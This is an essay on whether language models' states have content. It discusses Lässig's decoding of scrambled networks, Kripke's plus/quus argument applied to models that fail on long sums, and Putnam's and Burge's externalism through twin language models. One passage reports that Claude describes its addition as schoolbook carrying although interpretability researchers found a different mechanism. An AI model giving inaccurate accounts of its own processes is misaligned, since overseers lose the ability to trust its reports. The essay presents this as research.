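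His proposal presupposes a thinker with evidence, reasons and actions. Anyone applying it to a language model would first have to show that the model is such a thinker.

Chalmers combines internal structure with a link to the world. On his two-tier view, some other theory, perhaps a causal one, explains the content of a limited set of basic concepts, and inferences then determine the content of the rest. In the compass device, the relations "opposite" and "next to" alone leave eight possible interpretations. If something outside the structure makes a refer to north, two remain, and if something also makes b refer to east, only one does. Structure can thus determine much of what the states refer to, but only after some of them have acquired reference in another way.

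### Decoding a scrambled network

An experiment on small neural networks appears to show that structure can do all the work. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, starts from the idea that a brain state in which someone experiences a red square can't equally well be an experience of a green triangle. If conscious experience depends only on what is inside the brain, such states must represent their contents unambiguously. Lässig measures ambiguity as conditional entropy:

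Ambiguity = H(I|R)

Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains once we know the representation R. If n interpretations are equally probable, the ambiguity is log₂ n bits. In the original compass device, a is equally likely to stand for any of the four directions, so its ambiguity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If only one interpretation is possible, the ambiguity is zero.

Lässig trained networks to classify images of handwritten digits. Each had ten output units, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Some networks received standard training, and others received training with dropout, which randomly switches off some units (here 20% of those in the hidden layers) at each step. Lässig then scrambled the order of the output units and tried to work out which unit stood for which digit:

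1. For every pair of output units, calculate how similar their incoming weights are, which gives a ten-by-ten table.
2. Average the tables of five networks whose units are in a known order, to obtain a reference table.
3. For each of ten test networks, try all 3,628,800 orders of the units and choose the one that brings its table closest to the reference table.

In a second method, another neural network learned from 800 networks to identify units by these similarities. Lässig tested it on 200 others, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

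| Training | Units identified by matching | Units identified by learned decoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 10% |
| Standard | 38% | about 25% |
| With dropout | 100% | about 75% |

The two groups of trained networks classified digits almost equally well, so we couldn't have predicted the difference from their performance. Matching also worked well between networks with different hidden layers. But when Lässig used only two output units, matching fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Similarity is the same in both directions, so two units have only one similarity to compare, and swapping them doesn't change it. With more units, the pattern became less symmetrical and matching became more accurate.

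Lässig also tried to recover the positions of the input units, each of which receives one pixel of the image. The decoder accounted for up to 84% of the variation in the pixels' distance from the centre. A pixel near the top and one near the bottom can be equally far from the centre, so this result doesn't show that anyone could tell up from down by examining the network's structure.

The perfect score for digits means ambiguity fell to zero relative to ten candidate interpretations. Lässig acknowledges that the experiment measured H(I|R,C), where C is a context that includes the type of network, the data and the question the decoder has to answer. Outside that context, the candidates could include the numbers themselves, or shapes that people call threes. If n candidates fit the structure equally well and we have no other reason to prefer one, the ambiguity is log₂ n bits, which grows without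 limit as n increases.

The labels also came from outside the structure. If we swapped the labels "3" and "8" in all the reference networks, the matching procedure would pair the same units as before, but it would identify every unit for threes as a unit for eights. The original labels are correct because training on images of threes made one unit in each network respond to threes. That history isn't in the table of similarities, which is compatible with either labelling. Likewise, someone could perfectly align two copies of a map without place names and still not know which country it shows.

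Lässig objects that the decoder discovers structure instead of imposing an arbitrary code. This is true of the match between networks, so the result is more than a trick of interpretation. Lässig also argues that the dependence on context is a practical limitation, since a decoder could tell with 99.8% accuracy whether a dropout-trained network had learned from digits or from pictures of clothing. But that decoder, too, was trained on labelled examples and chose between two options. Lässig suggests that a universal decoder, trained on many kinds of network, could infer the context from structure as well. It would have more interpretations to choose from, but people would still have to supply the labels.

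## Kripke's rule-following argument applied to machines

Even if we had settled that two states in a network stand for the numbers 68 and 57, we would still have to say what the network does with them. If it outputs 125, the obvious answer is that it adds them. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke sets out an argument that nothing makes this answer right and its rivals wrong, whether a person or a machine does the calculation. He drew the argument from Wittgenstein's later work but did not claim it as his own view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes him as calling it "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke".

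### Plus and quus

Imagine a woman, Jones, who has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has worked out fits both functions. But for 68 and 57, plus yields 125 and quus yields 5. If she meant quus in the past and wants to use the word as before, she should answer 5.

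Kripke admits that the suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact must make it false, and the sceptic asks which fact that is. She grants Jones a perfect memory and full knowledge of her own mind and behaviour, so the question isn't how we could find out. The number 57 doesn't matter either, because any person has added only finitely many pairs of numbers, and there is always a version of quus that differs from addition only for pairs that person hasn't added.

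Jones's past answers can't determine which function she meant, because they fit both. Perhaps she followed an instruction for adding x and y, which was to count out a heap of x marbles and a heap of y marbles, then count them all together. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the result is 5 if either heap had 57 marbles or more. Any further instruction that explains "count" will contain words that the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way.

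A more promising candidate is what Jones is disposed to answer, including in cases she never meets. She would say 125, not 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists three problems with this proposal:

- **Finitude.** Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she had read them. She has no disposition to add these, so a quus that departs from addition only there fits all her dispositions.
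- **Error.** Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function for which 28 is correct, and he has made no mistake.
- **Normativity.** A disposition concerns what Jones will answer, whereas what she means is supposed to determine what she should answer.

Philosophers dispute whether meaning creates obligations, but the sceptic needs only the weaker assumption that it makes some answers correct and others incorrect. Her argument then runs:

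1. If Jones means plus and not quus, some fact about her makes this so.
2. That fact must determine the correct answer in every case, including cases she can't reach or would get wrong.
3. No fact about her does this.
4. Therefore, she doesn't mean plus rather than quus.

Kripke's argument applies to thoughts as much as to words. Unlike the permutation argument, it uses a reinterpretation that changes the truth values of some sentences. For example, "68 + 57 = 125" is false if "+" means quus. The argument directly challenges causal versions of conceptual-role semantics, because they explain content in terms of dispositions to infer.

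### Machines that break down

Kripke argued, in a long footnote and in lectures in 1984, that opening up a machine to see how it works doesn't settle which rule it follows. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a transcript of one lecture. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state's role makes it the state it is, much as a step in a program is the same step on any computer that runs it.

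Kripke begins with the fact that real machines, and presumably brains, have a limited number of internal states. This limit on memory doesn't prevent a machine from adding numbers of any length if the digits arrive one column at a time from the right, since it only has to store whether to carry. To add 68 and 57, it works out 8 + 7 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1. It then works out 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, writes 2, carries 1 and finally writes the 1. Multiplication requires more storage as the numbers get longer, so no machine with a fixed number of states can multiply every pair of numbers. Giving the correct product for every pair therefore can't be what makes a machine a multiplier.

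Saying that the machine runs an abstract program with unlimited memory doesn't settle which function it computes, because any physical machine that runs the program will sometimes malfunction and eventually break down. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as the function that yields the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise. If N has more digits than there are particles in the visible universe, no machine will ever write out a number that large, so no machine's behavior will ever show whether it computes multiplication or nultiplication. The column adder has the same problem, since its parts wear out too.

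Kripke rejects the natural reply that the machine *would* yield the right product if it didn't malfunction, because a machine malfunctions only relative to a program. Burgess regards this as the most important point in the discussion. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics doesn't describe what things are supposed to do. If a gear sticks and the machine shows zero, that is a fault in a multiplier, but a nultiplier with a small enough N should show zero. We hardly notice this with a pocket calculator because we know what its makers intended. We would have no such knowledge of a calculator that had just fallen from the sky.

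### A network that fails on long numbers

Neural networks provide real cases of this kind. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, trained language models on sums up to a certain length and then tested them on longer ones:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | Correct 1–2 digits beyond | Correct 3–4 digits beyond |
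|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column markers | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |

These are small models that had to answer at once, so the figures say little about large systems that can write out the steps or use a calculator. But they raise Kripke's question in a practical form. Is the Llama model adding, with errors, or is it correctly computing something else? There are at least three candidates for the function it is supposed to compute:

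| Function | Its wrong answers to short sums (about 5.6%) | Its wrong answers to long sums |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Errors | Errors |
| Addition up to 15 digits, and beyond that whatever the model outputs | Errors | Correct |
| Whatever the model outputs, at any length | Correct | Correct |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. The last function is trivial, since anything computes it perfectly, but the listed outputs don't rule it out.

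Barman and colleagues conclude that such models haven't acquired the rule for addition, because a system that had acquired it would keep adding correctly on longer numbers or get worse gradually. This is a reasonable inference about how the models work, but it isn't Kripke's conclusion, since his sceptic would raise the same doubt about a model that added perfectly at every length tested. Failure on long numbers also doesn't show by itself that a system isn't adding, since plenty of people who can add would get a 17-digit sum wrong in their heads.

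For the last row of results, the researchers marked each digit's column but supplied no procedure for carrying, and the retrained model did far better on long sums. This suggests that part of the problem may have been finding the digits that belong together, as when a child writes the columns crookedly. We would call that a mistake in adding only because we already take addition to be the task.

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues wrote an explicit rule for column addition into the prompt. The larger Qwen3-32B's accuracy still fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers. Even at five digits, it carried out the stated steps correctly in only 24 of its 90 correct answers. So a model's answers can agree with a rule in its prompt without the rule explaining those answers.

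### What the mechanism rules out

Researchers can also look for the procedure inside a network. An early success, by Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2023, concerned a small network trained to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours. The network had learned to represent numbers as angles and to combine them with a familiar identity from trigonometry, for suitable values of w:

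cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs to add, so one can test them all, which removes the finitude problem. The error problem remains, because if the network got one pair wrong, a complete list of its answers wouldn't show whether this was a mistake or the correct value of a slightly different function.

Language models have to learn arithmetic from text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found that the model uses two parallel paths, rather than a memorised table of sums or the method taught in schools. One path estimates the sum as about 92, from "something near 36" and "something near 60". The other works out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

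The path for final digits contains a small table, like the single-digit sums people memorise, but the model also uses it in text that isn't about arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the entry for 6 + 9 helps the model predict the year 1995, because volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998. This is good evidence that the model neither looks up whole sums in a table nor merely recalls exercises from its training text. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

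We can't tell from any of this which answer is correct. Suppose Claude had answered 85. A pupil who forgets to carry also gets 85, but Claude's mistake would probably have had a different cause, an estimate about ten too low. If the answer was supposed to be the sum, we could use the mechanism to explain what went wrong, but 85 is correct if the target was Smith's function, addition without carrying. Even when we describe one path as an *estimate* of the sum, we assume that the target is addition.

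Examining a network's mechanism can show that no part of it detects numbers above 56 and switches the output to 5. That finding concerns what the network will do, but the sceptic claimed only that 5 would be the correct answer, not that Jones would give it.

Burgess remarks that one can't ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying, though one can ask a person. One can now ask Claude, and the answer is that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the researchers found no such procedure. A more accurate report wouldn't answer the sceptic either, since she could reinterpret the word "added" in Claude's report just as she did in Jones's.

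### Ideal conditions and simplicity

Most replies reject the third premise by offering a fact that determines the function. Simon Blackburn points out that ordinary things can have dispositions they never exercise. A glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps Jones is likewise disposed to add numbers too long for her to read in her lifetime. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of glass, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. She could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that doesn't show that she is a potential world champion.

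We can specify a network's ideal conditions in many ways. The Qwen model got 34.20% of the longest sums right with column markers, but 10.35% with extra information about the size and digits of each number. What the original model would do with better resources therefore depends on which resources we give it.

Jared Warren's version deals with errors by counting only normal situations, in which Jones is clear-headed and nothing interferes with her thinking. On his account, she means addition if she stably gives the sum in those situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant a quus-like function but regularly gave the sum by mistake would pass the same test. The Llama model raises a different problem, because its weights are intact and the computer is working properly when it fails on a 17-digit sum. Either the model doesn't compute addition, or long numbers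 count as an abnormal situation, in which case we need a reason to call them abnormal other than that the model gets them wrong.

Stabler (1987) is more hopeful, arguing in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that a minor addition to the standard account of physical computation avoids the objection without circularity. Any such addition must define normal operation without mentioning the function we are trying to identify.

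Jones might also be disposed to correct her mistakes. But, as Block notes, two people who mean different functions might make all the same corrections, and it is hard to distinguish correcting an old practice from starting a new one. If engineers train the Llama model on 20-digit sums until it gets them right, for example, it is unclear whether they have corrected its addition or taught it a new function.

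A different reply is that addition is simpler than quus. David Lewis thought that some properties are naturally better candidates for reference, and he applied this idea to addition. He argued that to add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get big, and that quus is "worse by a disjunction". Critics object that Jones knows what she means without comparing theories of her own behaviour. This objection has less force for a network, since we can ask what it computes without supposing that it knows. Boghossian's objection applies to both Jones and the network, because it is unclear that any notion of naturalness covers mathematical functions as well as physical properties. For the failing network, addition is the simplest candidate but fits almost none of the answers to long sums, so somebody has to decide how much misfit to accept for the sake of simplicity.

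### Designers and training

For machines, the easiest answer is that the designers decide what counts as correct. Barman and colleagues set out to train models to add, so by their standard the wrong answers are errors. That is enough for anyone who wants to know whether to trust the output. But it doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, who can ask the same question about the researchers and demand to know what makes it the case that they meant plus. The network's standard also comes from its designers, as a thermometer's comes from its makers, which leaves open whether the network's states have content of their own.

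Perhaps training gives a network the function of adding, regardless of what anyone intended. Burgess doubts that selection can give the heart a function in this way. In his view, selection explains why hearts pump blood but doesn't make them *for* pumping. Defenders of theories of inner representation reject this doubt, but they still have to deal with quus. Training rewarded the Llama model for correct sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. That history fits addition, but it also fits a function that matches addition up to 15 digits and differs beyond that. Defenders need a further reason to say that training selected for addition rather than the other function.

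### The community, and whether machines are worse off

Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, accepts that no such fact exists but denies that this makes talk of meaning empty. We may say that Jones means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and if her wrong answers look like slips rather than bizarre answers such as 5 for 68 + 57. Saying so is useful because it helps us tell whom we can rely on, as when we buy five apples and need the grocer to count as we do.

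The Llama model passes the test for short sums. For long ones, the published results don't show whether it passes, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong whether one digit was off or all of them were. They also argue that other speakers continually hold a person to the rule, while a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". That is true of benchmarks, but chatbots also have users who object to wrong sums and developers who retrain them.

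Appealing to a community doesn't fully solve the problem, because a community has also added only finitely many numbers, so its practice fits some version of quus. Kripke can reply that agreement is not meant to make 125 correct, only to entitle us to say that Jones means addition. But critics such as Boghossian answer that this entitlement depends on conditions, and the sceptic questioned whether anything can meet or fail to meet a condition.

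Kripke's argument leaves machines no worse off than people. In some ways machines are easier cases, since we can run the same weights on as many sums as we like and inspect every activation. People may still have something that machines lack. Some philosophers hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state that we can't explain in other terms, and Boghossian is sympathetic to this view of thought. Kripke thought the view desperate because it leaves the state mysterious. It also provides no test for whether a network is in that state. Anyone who uses quus to show that machines never really add has to defend an answer of this kind for people and explain why it doesn't extend to machines.

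## Three arguments that content depends on the world outside

Kripke's sceptic asks which fact about Jones makes her mean addition, and finds none. Externalists think that, for many words and thoughts, it is a mistake to look only at the thinker for the facts that determine content. The best-known arguments for this come from Kripke, Putnam and Tyler Burge's work in the 1970s. They concern different kinds of word and require different things of the thinker, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

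### Gödel and Schmidt

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), which contains lectures he gave in 1970, Kripke attacks the description theory of names. On the version he considers, a speaker associates a cluster of properties with a name, and the name refers to the one thing that has most of them, with some properties counting for more than others. If no single thing meets this condition, the name doesn't refer. Even on this theory, reference depends partly on the world, since the world determines which things have the properties, but the speaker's beliefs determine what the referent must be like.

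Kripke first objects that Aristotle might never have gone into teaching. If "Aristotle" meant "the teacher of Alexander the Great", it would be contradictory to suppose that Aristotle never taught. But a description theorist can reply that the description only determines whom the name refers to, and that we keep using the name for that man when we imagine him leading a different life. Kripke needs another case to refute this weaker claim.

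Kurt Gödel is famous for proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Dayley's *By Gödel I Do Not Mean Schmidt* retells a case in which Gödel's brilliant but obscure friend Schmidt actually came up with the proof. Suppose a student, Ana, knows only one thing about Gödel, that he is said to have proved this theorem.

1. On the description theory, a name refers to whoever fits the description that the speaker associates with it.
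2. Schmidt fits the description that Ana associates with "Gödel".
3. But Ana uses "Gödel" to refer to Gödel, and what she believes about him is false.
4. Therefore, the description theory is wrong.

Holton (2005) summarises Kripke's alternative. Someone gives a person a name in an initial baptism, and the name passes from speaker to speaker, each intending to use it for whoever the previous one used it for. Ana got the name from a teacher, who got it from a book, and so on back to people who knew Gödel. She doesn't need to know any of these people or be able to describe Gödel correctly, but she has to intend to use the name for the same person her teacher did. If she names her tortoise Gödel, she doesn't have that intention when she uses the name for the tortoise, so she starts a new chain.

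A description theorist might say that "Gödel" refers to the person called "Gödel". Kripke replies that such descriptions can be circular. If I decide to use "Glunk" for the man I call "Glunk", I haven't picked anyone out. The description isn't circular if it mentions how *other* people use the name, but then the reference depends on those people, which is much of what an externalist wants to show. Kripke allows that descriptions sometimes do fix reference. For example, if the astronomer Leverrier used "Neptune" to name the planet that disturbed the orbits of certain others, before anyone had seen it, the name referred to whatever planet did so.

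The Gödel case, which concerns names, can be extended to compare two thinkers who are alike inside. Suppose another student, exactly like Ana, learned "Gödel" through a chain that leads back to a different man. On Kripke's picture, the two students refer to different men even though nothing inside them differs.

### Water on two planets

Putnam compares duplicates from the start. *Meaning and Reference* (1973) targets the pair of assumptions that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state and that a word's meaning determines what it refers to. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must refer to the same things. The longer version of the argument, *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), specifies that these are states a person could be in even if nothing else existed. This excludes jealousy of a rival, which requires that the rival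 exist.

The liquid in the lakes of Twin Earth looks and tastes like water, but it has a long, complicated chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. Putnam sets the example in 1750, when nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar₁ lives on Earth and his duplicate, Oscar₂, on Twin Earth.

1. Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ are in the same psychological state.
2. Oscar₁'s word "water" refers to H₂O, and Oscar₂'s refers to XYZ.
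3. Therefore, a speaker's psychological state doesn't determine what his words refer to.
4. Words of this kind that refer to different things differ in meaning.
5. Therefore, a speaker's psychological state doesn't determine what his words mean either.

Putnam supports the fourth line by imagining that the pronunciation of the Twin Earth word gradually changes to "quaxel". It would then be odd to say that "water" and "quaxel" mean the same but refer to different liquids.

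The second line is harder to defend, because it implies that Oscar₁'s word already excluded XYZ decades before any chemist could have done so. Putnam's defence starts from how people explain the word. Someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water", meaning that other things are water if they are the same liquid as this. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take much research. The explanation can also fail, for example if the glass contains gin. Someone from Earth who called XYZ "water" in 1750 therefore made a mistake that later chemists could have corrected. The chemists would have learned more about water without changing the word's meaning.

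Putnam makes this precise by contrasting two accounts of the word. W is any possible world, and x is anything in it:

(a) x is water in W if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff people call "water" in W.

(b) x is water in W if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff we call "water" in the actual world.

Suppose that XYZ had filled Earth's lakes. According to (a), water would have been XYZ. According to (b), which Putnam accepts, the lakes would have contained no water. If (b) is right, "water" works as Kripke thinks "Aristotle" does, since we keep its actual reference when we describe how things might have been.

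On this account, a speaker can refer to water without knowing anything about its composition. She or others in her community must have come across samples of it, and she must use the word for whatever is the same kind of stuff as those samples.

### Elms, beeches and gold

In the 1750 story nobody is an expert on water, so the surroundings have to fix the word's reference. For other words, Putnam thinks experts do much to fix the reference. He says he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are exactly the same. Yet when he says "elm", he refers to elms. If somebody insists that his mind must contain some difference, he moves the example to a Twin Earth where people swap the two words. His duplicate there refers to beeches when he says "elm", although the two men don't differ inside.

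Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can tell whether a ring is really gold. The wearers and sellers rely on those few, so the community can recognise gold even though most of its members can't. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. He compares a word like "gold" to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use alone. He conjectures that every linguistic community has some words like this, although he doesn't think "chair" is one of ours.

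The elm case also helps with an objection to the water case, which is that Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ may share one broad concept that covers both liquids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* reports Peter Unger's suggestion that XYZ might be a kind of water, depending on how we fill in the story. Eddy Zemach doubts that anyone in 1750 could have singled out H₂O by pointing at a glass. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, D. H. Mellor adds that scientists choose their specimens to fit what they already know, so the specimens can't constrain how the word is used. On this view, "water" applied to both liquids until chemists narrowed its meaning.

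Burge (1982) answers in *Other Bodies* that anyone who says this about water must say the same about aluminium and helium, which he finds completely implausible. But an opponent might accept it for aluminium too, at least for speakers who lived before modern chemistry. The elm case is harder for her. Putnam presumably believes that elms are not beeches. If both words expressed one concept that covered both trees, he would believe that trees of a certain kind are not trees of that same kind. The opponent could distinguish the concepts by adding "the kind that experts call 'elm'" to one of them, but then the experts help to fix the reference. So the broad concept is a serious alternative for "water" in 1750, but a poor one where speakers rely on a distinction that other people can draw.

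### From words to thoughts

Putnam's conclusion is about words, and he allows that the two Oscars' thoughts may be exact duplicates. Colin McGinn soon extended the argument to thoughts, and Burge argues that their contents differ, not just the things they apply to. His Earthling, Adam, hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. Adam's duplicate says the same words to himself, but his planet has never had any water, he has met nobody who has come across any, and no one there has a word for it. It is a mystery how he could have acquired the concept of water. If he somehow had it, many of his everyday beliefs, such as "that's water", would be false, although he formed them in the same way as Adam and they serve him equally well. It makes more sense to say that he hopes for "twater", Burge's name for XYZ.

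Their beliefs can differ in truth even when they aren't about any particular sample. Suppose someone tells each of them "Water lacks oxygen", and both believe it. Adam's belief is false, but his duplicate's is true if XYZ contains no oxygen.

One might instead say that the twins have the same thought about different things. Alfred looks at an apple and believes it is wholesome. If someone had secretly swapped it for a similar one that was rotten inside, his belief would have been false, but he would have thought the same thing about a different apple. Putnam encourages this comparison when he says that "water" has an unnoticed indexical component, as if it were partly like "here" or "I". When Putnam and his duplicate each think "I have a headache", they need not have different concepts of themselves.

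Burge agrees about the apple but not about water. "Here" refers to a different place when the speaker travels, but "water" still refers to the same liquid. An English speaker who visits Twin Earth and says "Water flows in that stream" is wrong, as Putnam holds. She would be right if "water" meant the liquid around here.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind* concludes that, on his view, meanings are in the head after all, but things outside it help determine what they are. Burge's reply shows that "water" isn't an ordinary indexical, but it leaves open whether the twins' thoughts also share a second, narrow content.

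### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge's own argument is about thoughts from the start, and it keeps the physical surroundings the same. The patient in *Individualism and the mental* (1979) has many true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better than cancer of the liver. He also believes, falsely, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

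Burge then imagines the same life in another community. Up to the visit, the patient has the same body, diseases and experiences, and he hears and speaks the same words. But doctors and dictionaries there also apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Philosophers have called this broader condition "tharthritis".

1. In the actual community, the patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh.
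2. In the imagined community he has no such belief, because "arthritis" means something else there and he has no other word for the disease.
3. He is exactly alike inside in both communities.
4. Therefore, what he believes depends partly on how other people use their words.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge says that he could have used a word for an artefact, a colour, a social role or an action instead. His conclusion therefore applies to much more than natural kinds. The patient need not understand the concept fully, but he must be a generally competent speaker who accepts some responsibility to the conventions of his community, as he does when he lets the doctor correct him.

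The first premise has attracted most of the criticism. Tim Crane points out that the patient has the same dispositions in both communities and infers that he has the same concept, tharthritis. On this view, the patient's belief that he has tharthritis in his thigh is true in both communities, and in the actual one he merely expresses it in the wrong words. Kent Bach likewise takes the patient's odd inferences about "arthritis" as evidence that he has some notion other than arthritis. But critics disagree about which concept he has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Georgalis thinks that in both communities the patient believes he has arthritis.

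The patient's reaction to the doctor counts against Crane's view. If the patient had believed all along that he had tharthritis, learning how doctors use the word "arthritis" would have given him a reason to look for another word, but not to change his mind about his thigh. Crane's view also implies that the patient and the doctor never disagreed, and that the patient wasn't expressing a belief about arthritis when he told her about his wrists. Fodor and Lepore drew the same strange consequences from holism.

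Crane can answer that the patient's readiness to accept correction is itself a disposition, and that it too is the same in both communities. But the same disposition can lead to different results, just as two drivers who each follow the car in front will end up in different towns if those cars are going to different towns.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that Burge never says how much understanding a person needs. Someone who thought arthritis was a kind of pasta would hardly have beliefs about the disease, however readily she accepted correction. Burge also admits that a person who only partly understands a concept has some other content that more or less captures his understanding, so critics see little reason to credit him with the standard content too. The objection shows that the threshold for sufficient understanding is vague, but the patient has many true beliefs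 about arthritis and is well above it.

Even if all three arguments succeed, they don't show that every content depends on the thinker's surroundings. In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey denies that Burge's cases establish such dependence for all general terms. It is hard to imagine that only one of two duplicates believes that something exists, however their communities use the word "exist". The word "and" may be another exception, because its role in inference seems to settle its meaning.

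### Whose intuitions?

All three arguments depend on judgements about imaginary cases, and people's judgements differ. Machery and colleagues reported in 2004 that most of the East Asian participants they surveyed had intuitions favouring the description theory of names. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noam Chomsky regards such intuitions as data at most for the study of how people ordinarily talk about minds, which need not affect the science of how minds work.

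In a 2008 blog post, *What Kripke Should have Said*, Stanley replies that Kripke has overwhelming arguments against the description theory even without examples like Gödel and Schmidt. One of these other arguments is that if a speaker had fixed the reference of "Gödel" by a description, she could be sure without research that Gödel, if he existed, fits it. Ana can't be sure, because she would have to look up who proved the theorem. Jonathan Weinberg responded in the comments that if the other arguments are enough, philosophers have a good reason to stop relying on cases.

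That would be harder for Putnam and Burge, whose arguments consist largely of cases. But they offer more than verdicts about those cases. Burge asks how someone could acquire the concept of water on a planet that has none, and Putnam points out that people actually rely on jewellers. A critic who doesn't share the verdicts still has to answer these points.

Philosophers are divided over externalism. In a 2009 PhilPapers poll cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 51.1% of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, 20% favoured internalism and 29% gave some other answer. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now", which is an exaggeration unless opinion has moved a long way since that poll.

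### The twins' conceptual roles

Block sets out a problem that Twin Earth raises for conceptual-role semantics. Oscar₁ infers from "this is water" that the stuff will quench his thirst, and reaches for the glass. Oscar₂ does the same, and the two would also match in any other circumstances, provided we describe those circumstances only by what happens inside their bodies.

1. The twins' states have the same short-arm roles.
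2. The twins' states have different contents.
3. If short-arm roles fixed content, states with the same short-arm role would have the same content.
4. Therefore, short-arm roles don't fix content.

A moderate holist proposes that content is some function f of a state's inferences. Let r be the short-arm role that the twins share. A function has only one value for each argument, but f(r) would have to be both the concept of water, for Oscar₁, and the concept of twater, for Oscar₂. So no function from short-arm roles alone can give the right contents.

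The case of the Oscars goes further than Putnam's permutation argument, which shows that other interpretations fit the same internal structure but leaves open whether any of them is ever the right one. The two Oscars are identical thinkers, yet a different interpretation is right for each.

The argument is compatible with some versions of conceptual-role semantics. Harman's is one of them, since the twins' long-arm roles can differ. Normative roles may differ as well, because "this is H₂O" arguably follows from "this is water" on Earth but not on Twin Earth. Block can also accept the conclusion, since he leaves reference to a separate part of his theory. Someone who holds that short-arm roles alone determine content has to deny that the twins' contents differ, and can appeal to the broad concept that covers both liquids.

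### The twin models

The story of the Oscars has a flaw. About 60% of the human body is water, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions. Oscar₂'s body must contain XYZ instead, so the two men aren't exact duplicates, and an internalist could appeal to this difference. It would be a strange defence, because the liquid in Oscar₁'s cells seems to have nothing to do with what he means by "water". To avoid the problem, Burge suggests switching to a word such as "aluminium" or "elm", for something the thinker doesn't eat or drink.

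The Twin Earth example can still use water when it is applied to software. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever distinguish an AI system as an abstract mathematical structure from the chips and wires that implement it. Two computers made of different materials can store exactly the same weights. A data centre on Twin Earth might cool its chips with XYZ instead of water, but the coolant isn't part of the weights or activations.

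So imagine two language models, one on each planet:

1. People on Earth write a huge body of text, and people on Twin Earth happen to write one that matches it character for character. (Texts that reveal the chemistry of the two liquids would differ, so engineers on both planets leave them out.)
2. The engineers build two networks of the same design with the same starting weights, and train them on these texts in the same order.
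3. Training therefore produces two models with identical weights.

The third step follows because each adjustment depends only on the current weights and the next piece of text:

wₜ₊₁ = U(wₜ, xₜ)

Here wₜ is the weights after t steps, xₜ is the text used at that step, and U is the training algorithm, including any random choices. We assume U is the same on both planets. If the models start with the same weights and read the same text, their weights will be the same after the first step and therefore after every later step. Real training runs can drift apart because computers round long sums in slightly different ways, but we assume these do not.

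Given the same prompt, the twin models have the same activations and assign the same probability to every token. Any experiment on their internal states would also have the same result in both. For example, if researchers swapped "water" for "wine" inside each model, as Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in Claude, both models would change their answers in the same way. Their short-arm roles are exactly the same, and we don't have to ignore what their bodies are made of to say so.

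The other premise, that their contents differ, is less secure for the models than for the Oscars. Oscar₁ has drunk water all his life, but if both models process only text, their only connection to either liquid is through what people wrote. An externalist who thinks that the Earth model's states are about H₂O, and its twin's about XYZ, has to show that this connection is enough. If it isn't, the models' states may have the same content, or none.

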